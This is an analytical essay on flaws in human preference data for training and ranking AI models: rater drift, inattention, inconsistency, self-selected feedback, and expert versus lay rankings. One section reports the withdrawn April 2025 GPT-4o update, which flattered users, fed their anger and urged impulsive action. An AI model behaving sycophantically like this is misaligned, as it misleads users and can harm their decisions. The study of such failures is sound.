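The usual many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a single severity for the whole exam. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) gives each rater a separate severity for every period, such as a day, and assumes that each day's value is probably close to the previous day's. If the other terms in the basic formula sum to 1, a rater whose severity climbs from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 will give the higher mark 73%, then 62%, then 50% of the time. Several raters score the same examinees, which helps the model distinguish a strict rater from a weak group of students. The model also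 measures how much each rater's severity changes over time. Uto cites earlier studies in which some raters stayed stable throughout marking and others changed gradually.

The changes researchers have measured are mostly small. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, compared examiners' marks on a national writing test in England with "true" marks agreed on by a panel of senior examiners. Most changes over the marking period were not statistically significant. On the shorter of two tasks, new examiners began about 0.9 of a mark too strict and had become half a mark more lenient by the fifth check. Experienced examiners began 0.4 of a mark too strict and became a quarter of a mark more lenient. Both groups' marking became more accurate as a result. The examiners knew that supervisors were checking these particular marks and could dismiss examiners for poor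 work, so their everyday marking may have been less steady.

Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* also reports small effects over a longer period. Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable across several rounds of tests. Essay scoring became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. In total, the drift changed students' final scores by less than one point on scales spanning more than 400 points.

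A small average change can hide larger changes in individual raters, and studies differ on how steady individuals are. Pinot de Moira and colleagues describe a ten-year study in which most judges kept about the same level of leniency, even after retraining. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, which followed examiners of written English from 2002 to 2014, found that individual severity was unstable and hard to predict from year to year. Old data became less useful as the group's membership changed.

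Experienced examiners may be a little stricter, as experienced Arena voters were. In *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, teachers with four to six years of rating experience were the strictest group, and those with none were the most lenient. The gap was small. A performance with a 50% chance of getting the higher of two marks from the experienced group would have had about a 56% chance from the inexperienced group. The study compared different teachers, so it cannot show whether individual teachers became stricter with practice.

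Marking guides and regular checks may explain why examiners drift less than Arena's voters, who have neither. Another reason may also be that school essays have not improved as fast as chatbots. Paid AI raters fall between the two groups because they have guidelines and supervisors but also read the output of every new model. The examiner studies suggest that guidelines could keep paid raters' standards fairly steady, though neither those studies nor the Arena data tested this.

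### When experience changes taste

Experience can change people's tastes as well as their standards. In *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) studied this using about 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films from five online collections. They started with a standard formula that predicts a rating from the reviewer's generosity, the product's popularity, and the match between the product and the reviewer's tastes. They then fitted five versions, one for each level of experience. For each reviewer with at least 50 ratings, a program chose when to move the reviewer up a level, and it never moved anyone back down.

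McAuley and Leskovec compared this with a model in which everyone on a site changed on the same dates. The model with personal timing had 10% less error on average when they tested both on each reviewer's latest ratings. Two people at the same stage of experience tended to rate alike even if they had joined years apart. Arena's newcomers seem to differ, since those who joined later cast harsher first votes. But someone new to Arena in 2024 may well have used chatbots for a year, so their first vote there is not necessarily a beginner's.

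The most experienced reviewers' average ratings did not differ significantly from beginners', but they rated the most popular products higher and the least popular lower. For example, beginners disliked light lager, and experienced reviewers disliked it more. The experienced reviewers also agreed with each other more than beginners did.

If AI raters changed in this way, most of their choices between two answers would stay the same and become more consistent, but close choices could still flip. On the website BeerAdvocate, beginners rated American pale wheat ales higher on average than English barleywines, while the most experienced reviewers rated the wheat ales lower. The difference in each case was under a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

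This evidence calls for care because "experience" is the researchers' name for whatever made reviewers change in a common direction, and they acknowledge other interpretations. Reviewers chose what to rate and knew what they were drinking, so some may have learned which beers the community admired. In most of the collections, the highest experience level also contained the most ratings. A product's average rating therefore partly reflects experienced reviewers' opinions, which makes them more likely to seem to favor popular products.

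### Correcting drift with frozen references

A developer can measure drift by regularly asking raters to judge something that has not changed. Chen and colleagues looked for drift in votes on the 18 unchanged models that had the most votes over at least four months. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18, so a developer tracking any of those 17 might have concluded that the model was getting worse.

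For each model, the researchers estimated how much harsher votes had become each month on pairs without that model, then subtracted that amount from the model's own results. Suppose people reject both answers on 15% of a model's pairs in January and 22% in June, while the rate for pairs without that model rises by 6 points. The corrected rise is 1 point. Across the 18 models, this correction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

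Saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference than unchanged models, which still receive new prompts. Exam boards have used a similar method. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, raters in one year rescored the previous year's test papers, which let researchers adjust the new scores for the change in raters. A developer could mix a few hundred saved answers into each month's work, though raters may start to recognize answers that appear too often.

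The correction removes only the drift that the references share with everything else. If raters became stricter about computer code but not about letters, the correction would miss this change if the references were mostly letters. Arena has used an unchanged model differently, by fixing one Mixtral model's score at 1,114 whenever it calculated its rankings. This keeps the scale fixed but cannot show whether people have become harder to satisfy, because the rankings depend only on the differences between models.

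### Which labels drift affects most

Drift most affects labels that compare an answer with a standard in the rater's head, such as scores out of five, thumbs up or down, and pass-or-fail judgments. A developer that keeps every answer with a thumbs-up from 2023 and 2024 will probably keep some weaker answers from 2023. Preference pairs built from scores given in different years can even favor the worse answer, just as pairs built from a lenient and a severe physician's scores can.

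Changing standards affect direct comparisons less, because the rater judges both answers by the same standard. The results still change if raters' tastes change, or if raters learn to notice an error in one of the answers. They also depend on how a ranking counts rejections. Chen and colleagues' ratings count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. In the example with 90 questions, that would lower A's score from 64% to 62% as the threshold rose, even though A's share of decisive votes stayed the same.

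Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters which answer in each pair is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. They also recommend reporting acceptability with and without the correction for drift. Developers need the corrected figure to tell whether a model has deteriorated. But if people now use the model for harder or more important work, the uncorrected figure is a better guide to whether it still meets their needs.

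## Attention, effort and the choice to give feedback

A rater's attention can change within an hour, even if their standards stay the same for months. Engagement affects preference data through both how carefully people judge and who chooses to judge at all. For example, a tired physician may skim past an overdose in the last line of an answer, while a patient may notice it but close the window without pressing thumbs-down. The error goes unrecorded in both cases, but rest would help only the physician, because the patient had already noticed it.

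### Guessing shrinks a preference, but shortcuts shift it

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who reads some pairs properly and guesses on the rest. Let η be the probability that the rater attends to a pair, and p the share of attentive raters who would choose answer A. Guesses pick A half the time, so A's share of the recorded choices is

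ηp + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer A, and raters pay attention 70% of the time and choose at random otherwise. The share of labels favoring A is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.71. Most labels still favor A, but a reward model fitted to them would learn a score difference of about 0.90 instead of 1.39.

A low β also shrinks preferences, but a rater with a low β makes fewer mistakes as the gap between the answers widens. A rater who guesses on 30% of pairs, by contrast, will pick the worse answer at least 15% of the time, however bad it is.

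Raters who stop paying attention may pick the longer answer rather than guess at random. Suppose 30% of raters do this, and 80% of the attentive raters prefer answer A. A then gets 86% of the recorded choices if it is the longer answer, but only 56% if it is the shorter one. When the preference is weaker, the recorded majority can reverse. If 65% of attentive raters prefer the shorter answer, it gets only 45.5% of the recorded choices, whereas random guessing would have left it ahead with 60.5%.

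*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length overview, lists a preference for longer answers among the common errors in preference data, but does not say how much of it comes from inattention. Raters could also use headings and bullet points, like length, as shortcuts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the broader possibility that changes in a rater's state while working systematically distort labels, and that the distortion survives training.

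### How raters read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters looked at. They took 1,000 pairs from the preference data that Anthropic published in 2022 and blurred the text, so raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They paid 300 crowd workers $3 each for a tutorial and ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

The raters often decided before they finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and they skipped more in the answer they rejected (22 words on average) than in the one they chose (16). Even a physician would therefore be more likely to miss an overdose in the last line of a long answer than one in the first line.

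Raters who agreed with each other read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). Those who disagreed read more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. The most likely reason is that when two answers are close, people hesitate more and disagree more often. A developer who assumes that slow raters are careful, or that fast ones are careless, could easily misjudge them. The method may have changed how people read, because some participants in a pilot said the mouse slowed them down and others felt it helped them focus.

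Attention also changes during a session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined labels for a public collection of small photographs. They found nine people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. The researchers chose these nine because their accuracy fell, so they are not typical, and chance may explain some of the drop.

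Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. They may have raised more false alarms because they were tired, or because they had become more cautious.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for "autopilot", in which a rater repeatedly gives the same label without much thought. Three people labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear trend for two of the three. Agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. Because these changes appeared across batches, they may reflect boredom with the whole project more than tiredness within a session.

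None of these three studies of change over time involved choices between chatbot answers. A photograph or a mammogram has a correct label, so researchers can measure when accuracy falls. When the choice is a matter of taste, a developer has to look for other signs of inattention, such as raters choosing differently when shown the same pair again.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues show that comparing raters with an expert, a common check, reveals little about attention when preferences are mixed. Suppose a fully attentive rater and an expert each have an 80% chance of picking A. They will agree on 68% of pairs. If the rater pays attention only 70% of the time and picks at random otherwise, agreement falls to about 63%, a difference that is hard to detect in a small sample. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, a developer would need to check 100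 to 500 labels to tell careful raters from careless ones, even if the checker knew exactly how many people preferred each answer.

They propose giving raters some pairs twice. The chance that a rater makes the same choice both times is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ measures how unsettled the rater's views are. At δ = 0, an attentive rater always repeats the choice, and at δ = 1 they are as likely to switch as not. For a rater with settled views, a fall in η from 1 to 0.7 lowers the repeat rate from 100% to 85%, which is much easier to detect than a fall from 68% to 63%.

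A low η and a high δ both lower the repeat rate, so repeats alone do not show whether a rater was careless or undecided. The three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a 68% repeat rate, which implies η(1 − δ) = 0.36. The raters could have read every pair carefully but had very unsettled views (δ = 0.64), or they could have had settled views but attended only 36% of the time. Many combinations in between fit equally well. The formula fits this test only roughly, because raters could also change their answer to "about the same".

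When people had first called one answer "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Unsettled views would produce this pattern, since people should change their minds more often over close calls. But the two groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What inconsistent raters do to the majority

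In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded judgments do not express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

The researchers tested two datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference, because nobody could plausibly hold a strong view about such an exchange. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether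 the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

The researchers acknowledge that these categories are their own interpretations, and nobody asked the raters for their reasons. The raters scored replies within conversations, so a polite "You're welcome" might get a lower score after a disappointing exchange. The sample contained only contradictions, so it cannot show how common they are.

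In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and report gaps of at least 15 points in 36% of comparisons. This figure overstates inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs they considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 large gaps, the prompt they classified as more harmful was also rated more harmful.

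The three pairs that differed only in wording are a better test. In 17% of these comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. On average, raters scored one wording 15 points higher than the other. Random clicking would not favor one wording, so raters were probably reacting to the words.

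Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the majority label. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and compared how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme with how widely random sets of that rater's scores varied. They split the raters at the median and simulated panels of five, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

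The appendix suggests a smaller effect than the headline figure of 18.6%. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 prompts flipped when the panels contained only consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they contained only inconsistent ones. The headline figure seems to add the two, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone flips about 11%. Removing a random half of the raters would be a useful comparison, because that would also flip some close cases.

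The consistent raters also scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, because inconsistent raters judged more permissively. Their measure allows another explanation. Someone who gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 90 to a request for a pupil's personal details will look inconsistent on privacy, though they may have judged both carefully, while someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 will look consistent. People who distinguish between prompts this way may well seem more permissive than people who condemn a whole topic.

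Random clicks could also contribute, since they average about 50 and would lower a rater's mean if most prompts deserved a higher score. The raters judged single prompts, so the result does not show how many choices between two answers would flip.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain these raters' inconsistencies, which remain among people who passed attention checks and vary with wording and subject. The variation is stronger evidence than the attention checks, because the nine people whose accuracy fell in the study by Mou and colleagues had also passed such checks. Inattention probably explains some cases. For example, one PRISM rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, and probably did not read it the first time.

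Whether to remove inconsistent raters depends on why they are inconsistent. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always choose answer A, and the other 40 choose it half the time. A's recorded share is 80%, and removing the 40 inconsistent raters raises it to 100%. If they were careless and would have chosen A after reading properly, removing them corrects the data. If they read both answers and judged them about equally good, removing them discards real opinions and makes a mild preference look unanimous.

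Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of situations has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from. They want to exclude only responses that reflect no preference, and they leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. Their results count against removing raters entirely. Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, which varied more between themes than between raters. Removing a rater for inconsistent answers about privacy would also discard that rater's consistent judgments about violence.

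A developer could distinguish careless raters from undecided ones by asking inconsistent raters to judge some pairs again with more time, better pay and an "unsure" button. Careless raters should become more consistent, and undecided ones should use the button. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even 20 are too few to judge an individual, because a person who repeats 80% of choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%.

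A rater can be consistent and still judge badly. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice whenever a comparison is repeated, and so will a lay rater who misses the overdose in an answer each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose basing raters' pay on this consistency, which would reward both raters.

### Who presses the button

Outside paid work, people choose whether to give feedback, and very few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat tool for software developers and found that users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two large collections of chat logs and found that users' later messages often contained complaints but rarely praise.

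A low response rate matters mainly when the people who respond are not typical, and according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), they are mostly the very satisfied and the very dissatisfied. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them press thumbs-up, while 5% of the 200 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The developer receives 8 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, which shows 44% approval instead of 80%. In the paper's simulations, the plain average missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. Because the researchers built the bias into the simulations, these results show how large the error could be but don't measure it for any real product.

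A change in who responds can also look like a change in quality. If a more flattering version of the assistant makes satisfied users twice as likely to press thumbs-up, approval in the example rises from 44% to 62%, even though no more users are satisfied.

Voting websites attract a different kind of volunteer. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a site where visitors compare three-dimensional objects that AI systems have made from pictures. By May 2025, 8,096 people had cast 123,243 votes. The median voter cast 8, and 3.7% of voters cast more than 50. Those roughly 300 heavy voters must have cast at least 12% of the votes and may have cast far more, although Ebert takes the figures as evidence of broad participation.

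Voters favored objects that look good at first glance. One system could produce the same object either in a bright format that is hard to edit or as a mesh, which animators and game developers can use. The bright version's rating was 78 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. Ebert suggests that people comparing objects quickly favor color and brightness over structure, which takes longer to inspect. But the voters may not have planned to animate anything, in which case their choices were sensible.

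The site also flags accounts as fraudulent if their votes differ too much from the consensus. It had flagged only 31 accounts, but this rule cannot distinguish a cheat from a professional with unusual standards.

### Heavy and casual users

Frequent AI users have more chances to give feedback, so their views may count for more. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users in late 2025, mostly through professional networks and technology forums on Reddit. ChatGPT users who used AI chat tools daily rated ChatGPT 3.89 out of 5 on average, while those who used them less often rated it 3.28.

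Frequent use may help people get better results, but people who dislike a tool also tend to stop using it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second group had only 25 people. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

The survey also had its own selection problem. Daily users made up 81% of the people who finished it but 29% of those who gave up partway, so a developer that relies on long questionnaires will hear mostly from enthusiasts.

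On Arena, experienced voters rejected both answers more often than other voters did, so heavy users are not always easier to please. A person can like a product overall and still be quick to reject a poor answer. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the developer asks about the product or about individual answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

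OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Both sets of results looked good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles well, so their expertise was in how the model should behave rather than in a subject such as medicine. OpenAI chose to trust the users'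 response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It finished the release on April 25 and began restoring the old version on April 28.

The case shows that ordinary users' feedback can conflict with trained raters' impressions, and that the developer may regret following the users. It does not show why the users liked the update. The people who pressed the buttons may have been unusual, or most people may enjoy agreement at first and tire of it later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, favors the second explanation. It says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

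The testers' success is also easy to exaggerate in hindsight. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. To know how far to trust such a feeling, a developer would need to count how often testers have it about updates that turn out well.

OpenAI said it would give hands-on testing more weight, test specifically for sycophancy, and be willing to block a release over a model's behavior even when A/B results are good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Because those users will also be self-selected, OpenAI would still need to ask a random sample of other users for feedback, and ask them again after several weeks, when they may have tired of the flattery.

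## Whether experts rank whole models differently

Rankings of AI models combine thousands of separate votes. Experts and lay raters can therefore disagree about many individual answers and still put the models in the same order, as long as neither group consistently favors particular models more than the other does. When professional translators and crowd workers scored the same translations, the two groups ranked the translation programs differently. Chatbots are harder to study this way because, on most public leaderboards, people vote on answers to their own questions, and experts ask different questions from everyone else.

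### How questions can change a ranking

Physicians and patients can rank two models differently because they ask different questions, even if both groups would make the same choices when shown the same answers. Suppose model A is better than model B at hard medical questions and worse at easy ones, so that A wins 70% of votes on hard questions and 40% on easy ones, whichever group is judging. If 60% of physicians' questions are hard, A wins 58% of their votes (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40). If 20% of patients' questions are hard, A wins 46% of theirs. The physicians then rank A first, and the patients rank B first.

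Real questions can differ this much. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied people using chatbots through an app run by the data company Scale AI. A language model rated 61% of healthcare professionals' medical questions and 51% of legal professionals' legal questions as highly difficult, meaning that a good answer would take an advanced degree. The topics differed too. Healthcare professionals asked 11% of all the health questions, but 24% of those about surgery and under 3% of those about sleep and fatigue.

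Prompt difficulty can also affect which model wins. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compared versions of Claude with and without extended reasoning. The reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. People who ask harder questions could therefore rank reasoning models higher even if they judge answers the same way as other people.

### Votes by profession

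Scale's app gives people who work on its Outlier platform free use of leading models. It sometimes shows them two answers to their latest message, without the models' names, and asks which is better. Voting is optional and unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale uses the votes for a public leaderboard called Showdown.

Gu and colleagues analyzed 108,176 of these comparisons, made between May 2024 and November 2025. They used a language model to sort the latest job title on each voter's résumé into one of 12 professions. A nurse's vote counted as a healthcare vote even if the question was about a holiday, so the main analysis compares voters by profession rather than experts judging questions in their own field.

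The researchers fitted the votes twice. The simpler version ignored profession but allowed for differences in the answers' length, formatting and loading time. The fuller version also let preferences between models vary by profession. They compared the two with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the fuller version makes the votes that people actually cast:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with profession − log-likelihood without it)

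The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities that the formula gives to the recorded votes. Adding profession meant estimating 209 extra numbers, which always improves the fit a little because they can match accidents in the data. If profession made no difference, LR would average 209 and usually fall within about 40 of that. It was 392.62, far too high to be explained by chance (p < 0.001). When the researchers also allowed for the topic of each question, LR was 304.65, still highly significant.

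With this many votes, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Half of 392.62 is about 196, which works out to about 0.002 units of log-likelihood for each of the 108,176 comparisons. Knowing the voter's profession would therefore raise the probability given to a typical vote from, say, 60% to 60.1%. Adding 209 uninformative parameters would have produced more than half of this improvement.

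When a contest is close to even, shifting the win probability by s improves the log-likelihood by about 2s² per vote. By this rough calculation, the improvement beyond chance corresponds to a shift of about 2 percentage points if it is spread evenly across votes. If it all came from one profession that cast 5% of the votes, that profession would differ from the rest by about 9 points. The overall test therefore can't rule out large differences for a few models or professions.

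Both results are significant, but adjusting for topic cut the amount by which LR exceeded 209 from about 184 to 96, so topic may account for roughly half of the apparent effect of profession. If the topics were as broad as those in Scale's technical report, a surgeon's question about an operation and a parent's question about sleep could both count as health. Also controlling for difficulty might reduce the effect further, but Gu and colleagues do not report such a test.

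Differences between professions may also reflect other traits of their members. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (2025), Gu reports that rankings on Showdown differ by region, language and age. If software engineers are younger than lawyers or live in different countries, age or location may explain some of the difference between their votes. The standard test also treats every vote as independent, so several votes from one person with unusual tastes can look like evidence about a whole profession. According to the technical report, though, most people on Showdown had voted only a few times.

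### Software engineers and code

Gu and colleagues also looked at 32,535 comparisons about coding, a subject that matches software engineers' profession. Software engineers gave all four versions of Claude 4.5 much higher scores than people in other professions did.

This is a more relevant comparison, but the two groups still asked different questions. Software engineers and data and IT staff wrote half of all technology questions about managing large-scale infrastructure, but only 22% of those about spreadsheets and similar tools. If the Claude models were especially good at infrastructure, engineers would give them higher scores even if everyone judged code the same way.

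The "non-experts" in the coding comparison were Scale's contributors in every other profession, including data and IT staff, many of whom presumably write code for a living. Contributors in general are also highly educated. In the technical report, 89% had at least some college education, and 57% were in professional jobs or had done doctoral-level study or research. The gap between engineers and the general public could therefore be wider than the one Gu and colleagues found.

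A model's score among engineers can't be compared directly with its score among other people, because Scale fixes one model, Llama 4 Maverick, at the same score in both groups' rankings. If engineers disliked that model more than other people did, every other model would score higher among engineers. Only the score gaps within each ranking show which models a group preferred.

Outsiders cannot easily check this analysis because Scale AI does not share the votes behind the leaderboard. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells access to verified experts who evaluate and rank models, and customers have more reason to pay for this if they believe experts rank models differently. The analysis may still be right, but independent evidence would be more convincing.

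### Expert questions on Arena

LMArena introduced a ranking called Arena Expert in November 2025. The following month it published *Studying the Frontier*, in which LMArena compared models' scores on this ranking with their scores in general. Two models that were almost level in general were far apart on expert prompts:

| | General | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
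| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Expected share of votes for Claude, leaving out ties | 49% | 65% |

The last row uses Arena's version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a lead of d points gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 105 points therefore means winning about 65% of the time.

The exact gap is uncertain. LMArena chose this pair from 139 models as a striking example, so a repeat with new votes would probably show a smaller difference. The scores are also imprecise because expert prompts are scarce. When the ranking launched, the margins of error for its top 30 models ranged from 12 to 36 points. If both models had a margin of 30, the gap could plausibly be from about 63 to 147 points, which would still give Claude a clear lead, with a win rate of 59% to 70%.

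LMArena attributes the difference to experts having higher standards than general users, but it does not check who the voters are. According to *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, LMArena uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify each prompt by whether it shows the reasoning and framing of an expert. About 5.5% of prompts pass. One that passed was a request for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist, which a student could have written as easily as an economist. An economist's request for a dinner recipe would be left out.

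Arena Expert therefore selects prompts by the question asked rather than by who asked it. Arena's help page obscures this by saying the prompts come from "expert contributors". People who ask expert-sounding questions are probably more knowledgeable than the average visitor, but nobody knows by how much. LMArena's rankings for occupations work similarly, so a high score in medicine means a model did well on medical questions, whether or not physicians asked them.

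Scores are also more spread out on expert prompts. The top 30 models span 84 points, compared with an average of 56 in random samples of the same number of votes from all prompts. More careful voters (a higher β) could widen the spread but wouldn't change the order. Greater care alone would increase Grok's 5-point lead over Claude to 7 or 8 points, but Grok trails by 105 on expert prompts. Either Claude's answers were better on these questions, or the people who asked them valued different things.

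Some of the evidence suggests that the rankings differ because of the questions experts ask. Reasoning models typically scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than they did overall, while other models typically scored 9 points lower. Scale found that reasoning models had a similar advantage on difficult prompts. However, reasoning cannot explain the largest change, because Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and about 52 with it.

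LMArena also compared its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on professional tasks and experts' judgments. The two rankings share five models, which form ten pairs. They order nine of those pairs the same way if GDPval used the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1, but only seven if it used the other version. LMArena did not know which version GDPval used. The comparison mildly supports using the tags to find professional questions, but it does not show how lay people would have judged the same work.

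LMArena has a commercial interest too, as it sells evaluations based on human feedback to AI developers and other companies. But it released 5,000 of the expert conversations, so outside researchers can at least check whether the questions deserve to be called expert.

### The same answers, different raters

Researchers can have several kinds of rater judge the same answers, which separates differences in how they judge from differences in what they ask. Few public datasets allow this. In PRISM, for example, each person scored replies in their own conversations, so no two people judged the same answers.

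MultiPref is an exception. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 10,461 answer pairs, each judged by two raters with graduate degrees in a relevant field and two crowd workers. The raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). Because all four raters of a pair judged the same answers to the same prompt, a difference between the groups can't be explained by experts asking harder questions.

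*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the four raters had conflicting preferences on about 39% of pairs, not counting those where every rater saw at most a slight difference. In a sample of these conflicts, length or level of detail played a part in 38% and errors in 14%. Differences in taste therefore seem to matter more in this dataset than mistakes that only some raters notice. But these figures cover disagreements between any of the four raters, including between two experts.

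Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared experts with crowd workers. The two experts disagreed on half the pairs, so Jha's main analysis used only the 2,885 pairs on which both experts gave the same verdict and both crowd workers gave the same verdict. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs. On 9.2%, the groups chose opposite winners. In the remaining disagreements, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

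Even so, the experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order. A reversed choice moves a win from one model to another, and across thousands of pairs most of these gains and losses cancelled out. Each model's win rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between the two groups.

### How much of the disagreement comes from expertise?

The 9.2% may have little to do with expertise. Suppose four raters have identical knowledge and tastes, and each picks the better answer 80% of the time. If we split them into two pairs and keep only the comparisons where the two raters in each pair agree, the pairs will still choose opposite winners 11% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68²), purely because of inconsistency.

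In Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, the researchers who created the benchmark and the experts they recruited judged the same answers. The two groups again ranked six models identically, but they chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous. Another reason for caution is that these groups, both fairly specialized, reversed each other's choices almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

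Jha did find a hint of a consistent difference in MultiPref. Three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts. The gap was 4 to 7 percentage points on pairs where the models gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places, and 2 to 4 points across all pairs. The models' preferences may be closer to the crowd workers', or the crowd workers may have been more consistent. A researcher could test whether expertise matters by randomly relabeling two of each pair's four raters as "experts" and recounting the reversals. If the count hardly changed, expertise would explain little of it.

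### Why six models are not enough

Two models can swap places only if their scores shift relative to each other by more than the gap between them. In MultiPref, the gaps between neighboring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping when the raters changed. The chance of any change in the ranking was 28%, so the perfect match was partly luck.

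Models on longer leaderboards have closer scores, so the same differences between raters change the ranking more often. Jha calculates that at least one model would move in 86% of ten-model rankings and in nearly all twenty-model rankings, assuming that the models are evenly spaced and their scores shift independently. Even a swap between eleventh and twelfth place would count. Models with close scores could also easily change places if a developer hired a second group of the same kind of rater.

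The result also depends on how a researcher handles split votes. Jha tried four tie-breaking rules on all 10,461 pairs. Three left the ranking unchanged, but the fourth changed the positions of four of the six models. When each group has only two raters and they often disagree, the tie-breaking rule can affect the result more than who the raters are.

MultiPref cannot fully replace rankings like Showdown and Arena, because its raters judged answers to prompts they had not written. A surgeon who asks about an operation knows how they will use the answer, and may value a detail that another surgeon would find unnecessary. MultiPref also covers many subjects, so a large difference over medical answers might not show in the overall results.

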